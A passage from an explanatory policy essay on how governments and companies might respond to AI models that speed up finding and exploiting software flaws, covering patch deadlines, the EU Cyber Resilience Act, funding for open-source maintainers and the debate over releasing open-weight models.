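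The agencies called these measures familiar but newly urgent. Several also work against flaws nobody has found yet. An attacker can't directly reach a machine that is not connected, whatever model they have, and an organisation with tested backups can recover from an attack it failed to prevent. Such measures are especially useful for power plants and hospitals that cannot install patches quickly.

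Uren takes the statement to mean that governments can no longer keep dangerous models from attackers. The agencies did not make that claim, and their statement does not mention open-weight models. Uren advises preparing for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and spending less effort on export bans and compulsory safeguards.

The statement is only advice, but a government can also make software safer before anyone buys it by putting duties on the manufacturer. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will require makers of connected products to design them securely, supply security updates, normally for at least five years, and keep a list of the main software components in each product. Such a list would have helped suppliers find out which of their products contained PHP. As adopted, the Act applies these duties from December 2027, and the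 wait until then is several times as long as the lag.

Governments can also set deadlines for installing patches. In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to fix listed flaws that attackers were already exploiting, usually within two weeks for newer flaws. If an attacker can build an exploit in two days, a two-week deadline leaves a long time to use it. A shorter deadline would suit an ordinary website, but installing an untested patch may shut down a power plant.

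Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology consider this the harder part of the problem. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), they argue that AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but somebody has to make sure the patches work and install them on fragile, understaffed systems. They criticise the federal government for cutting CISA's resources while leaving AI companies to organise much of the defence. They want the government to measure the country's exposure, test how systems hold up under attack, and shorten recovery times.

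Money for open-source maintainers could have an even more direct effect, because so many repairs are waiting for them to find time. AI companies have mostly given them free use of models. Of the roughly $104 million Anthropic committed in April, only $4 million was cash. In August it added a fund of $35 million in credits for work such as patching flaws and automating repairs. Maintainers can use credits to generate draft patches, but they still have to decide whether each patch is safe to publish. A government could pay people to review patches for the programs that hospitals and utilities depend on most, including programs whose maintainers have never asked for help.

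Small organisations need someone else to install their updates. A dental practice will gain little from access to a powerful model if nobody there can judge its findings. It would be better off with software that its supplier patches automatically, or with a hosting company that must update its customers' sites. Governments could pay for shared security teams for schools and local councils, and require any software sold to these bodies to update automatically.

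### Who gains more from open models?

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders also need models they can download. Microsoft's open letter of July 2026 says that, since attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect and simulate attacks. Eight of the eleven partners that got Mythos Preview at its launch signed the letter, including Microsoft, Google and the security company Palo Alto Networks, so its support is not limited to companies that closed developers left out. However, several of these eight partners also make money from open models.

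Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that wide access seemed "at least as likely" to help attackers more than defenders. He wants tests before release to settle the question.

There is good evidence that strong models help defenders who can act on what the models find. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that after its work on Firefox, defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". But Mozilla used a restricted model, has its own security team, and can update most users automatically. Its experience supports giving defenders strong models more than it supports publishing the weights. The case for publication is stronger for defenders whom the access schemes exclude and for those who can't send confidential code to another company.

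In much open-source software, one more tool for finding flaws would do little to help defenders, because maintainers already have thousands of reports they haven't dealt with. An attacker needs only one of those flaws and can use it as soon as the exploit works. In Epoch AI's Firefox study, Ament and colleagues describe the same imbalance even where the maintainer fixes flaws quickly, but they make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

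On this evidence, the letter's claim is most plausible for organisations that write, run and update their own systems, and least plausible where many separate users have to install a patch. Its plausibility also depends on timing. A model that mainly helps attackers in the month of its release may help defenders more a year later, once they have repaired the flaws it can find.

Pre-release testing can therefore answer only part of Amodei's question. It can measure how well a model builds exploits, but the damage also depends on how many people still run the vulnerable software. To judge whether defenders are ready for a release, a regulator would need regular figures on how long different kinds of organisation take to install critical patches, including small organisations that seldom report anything.
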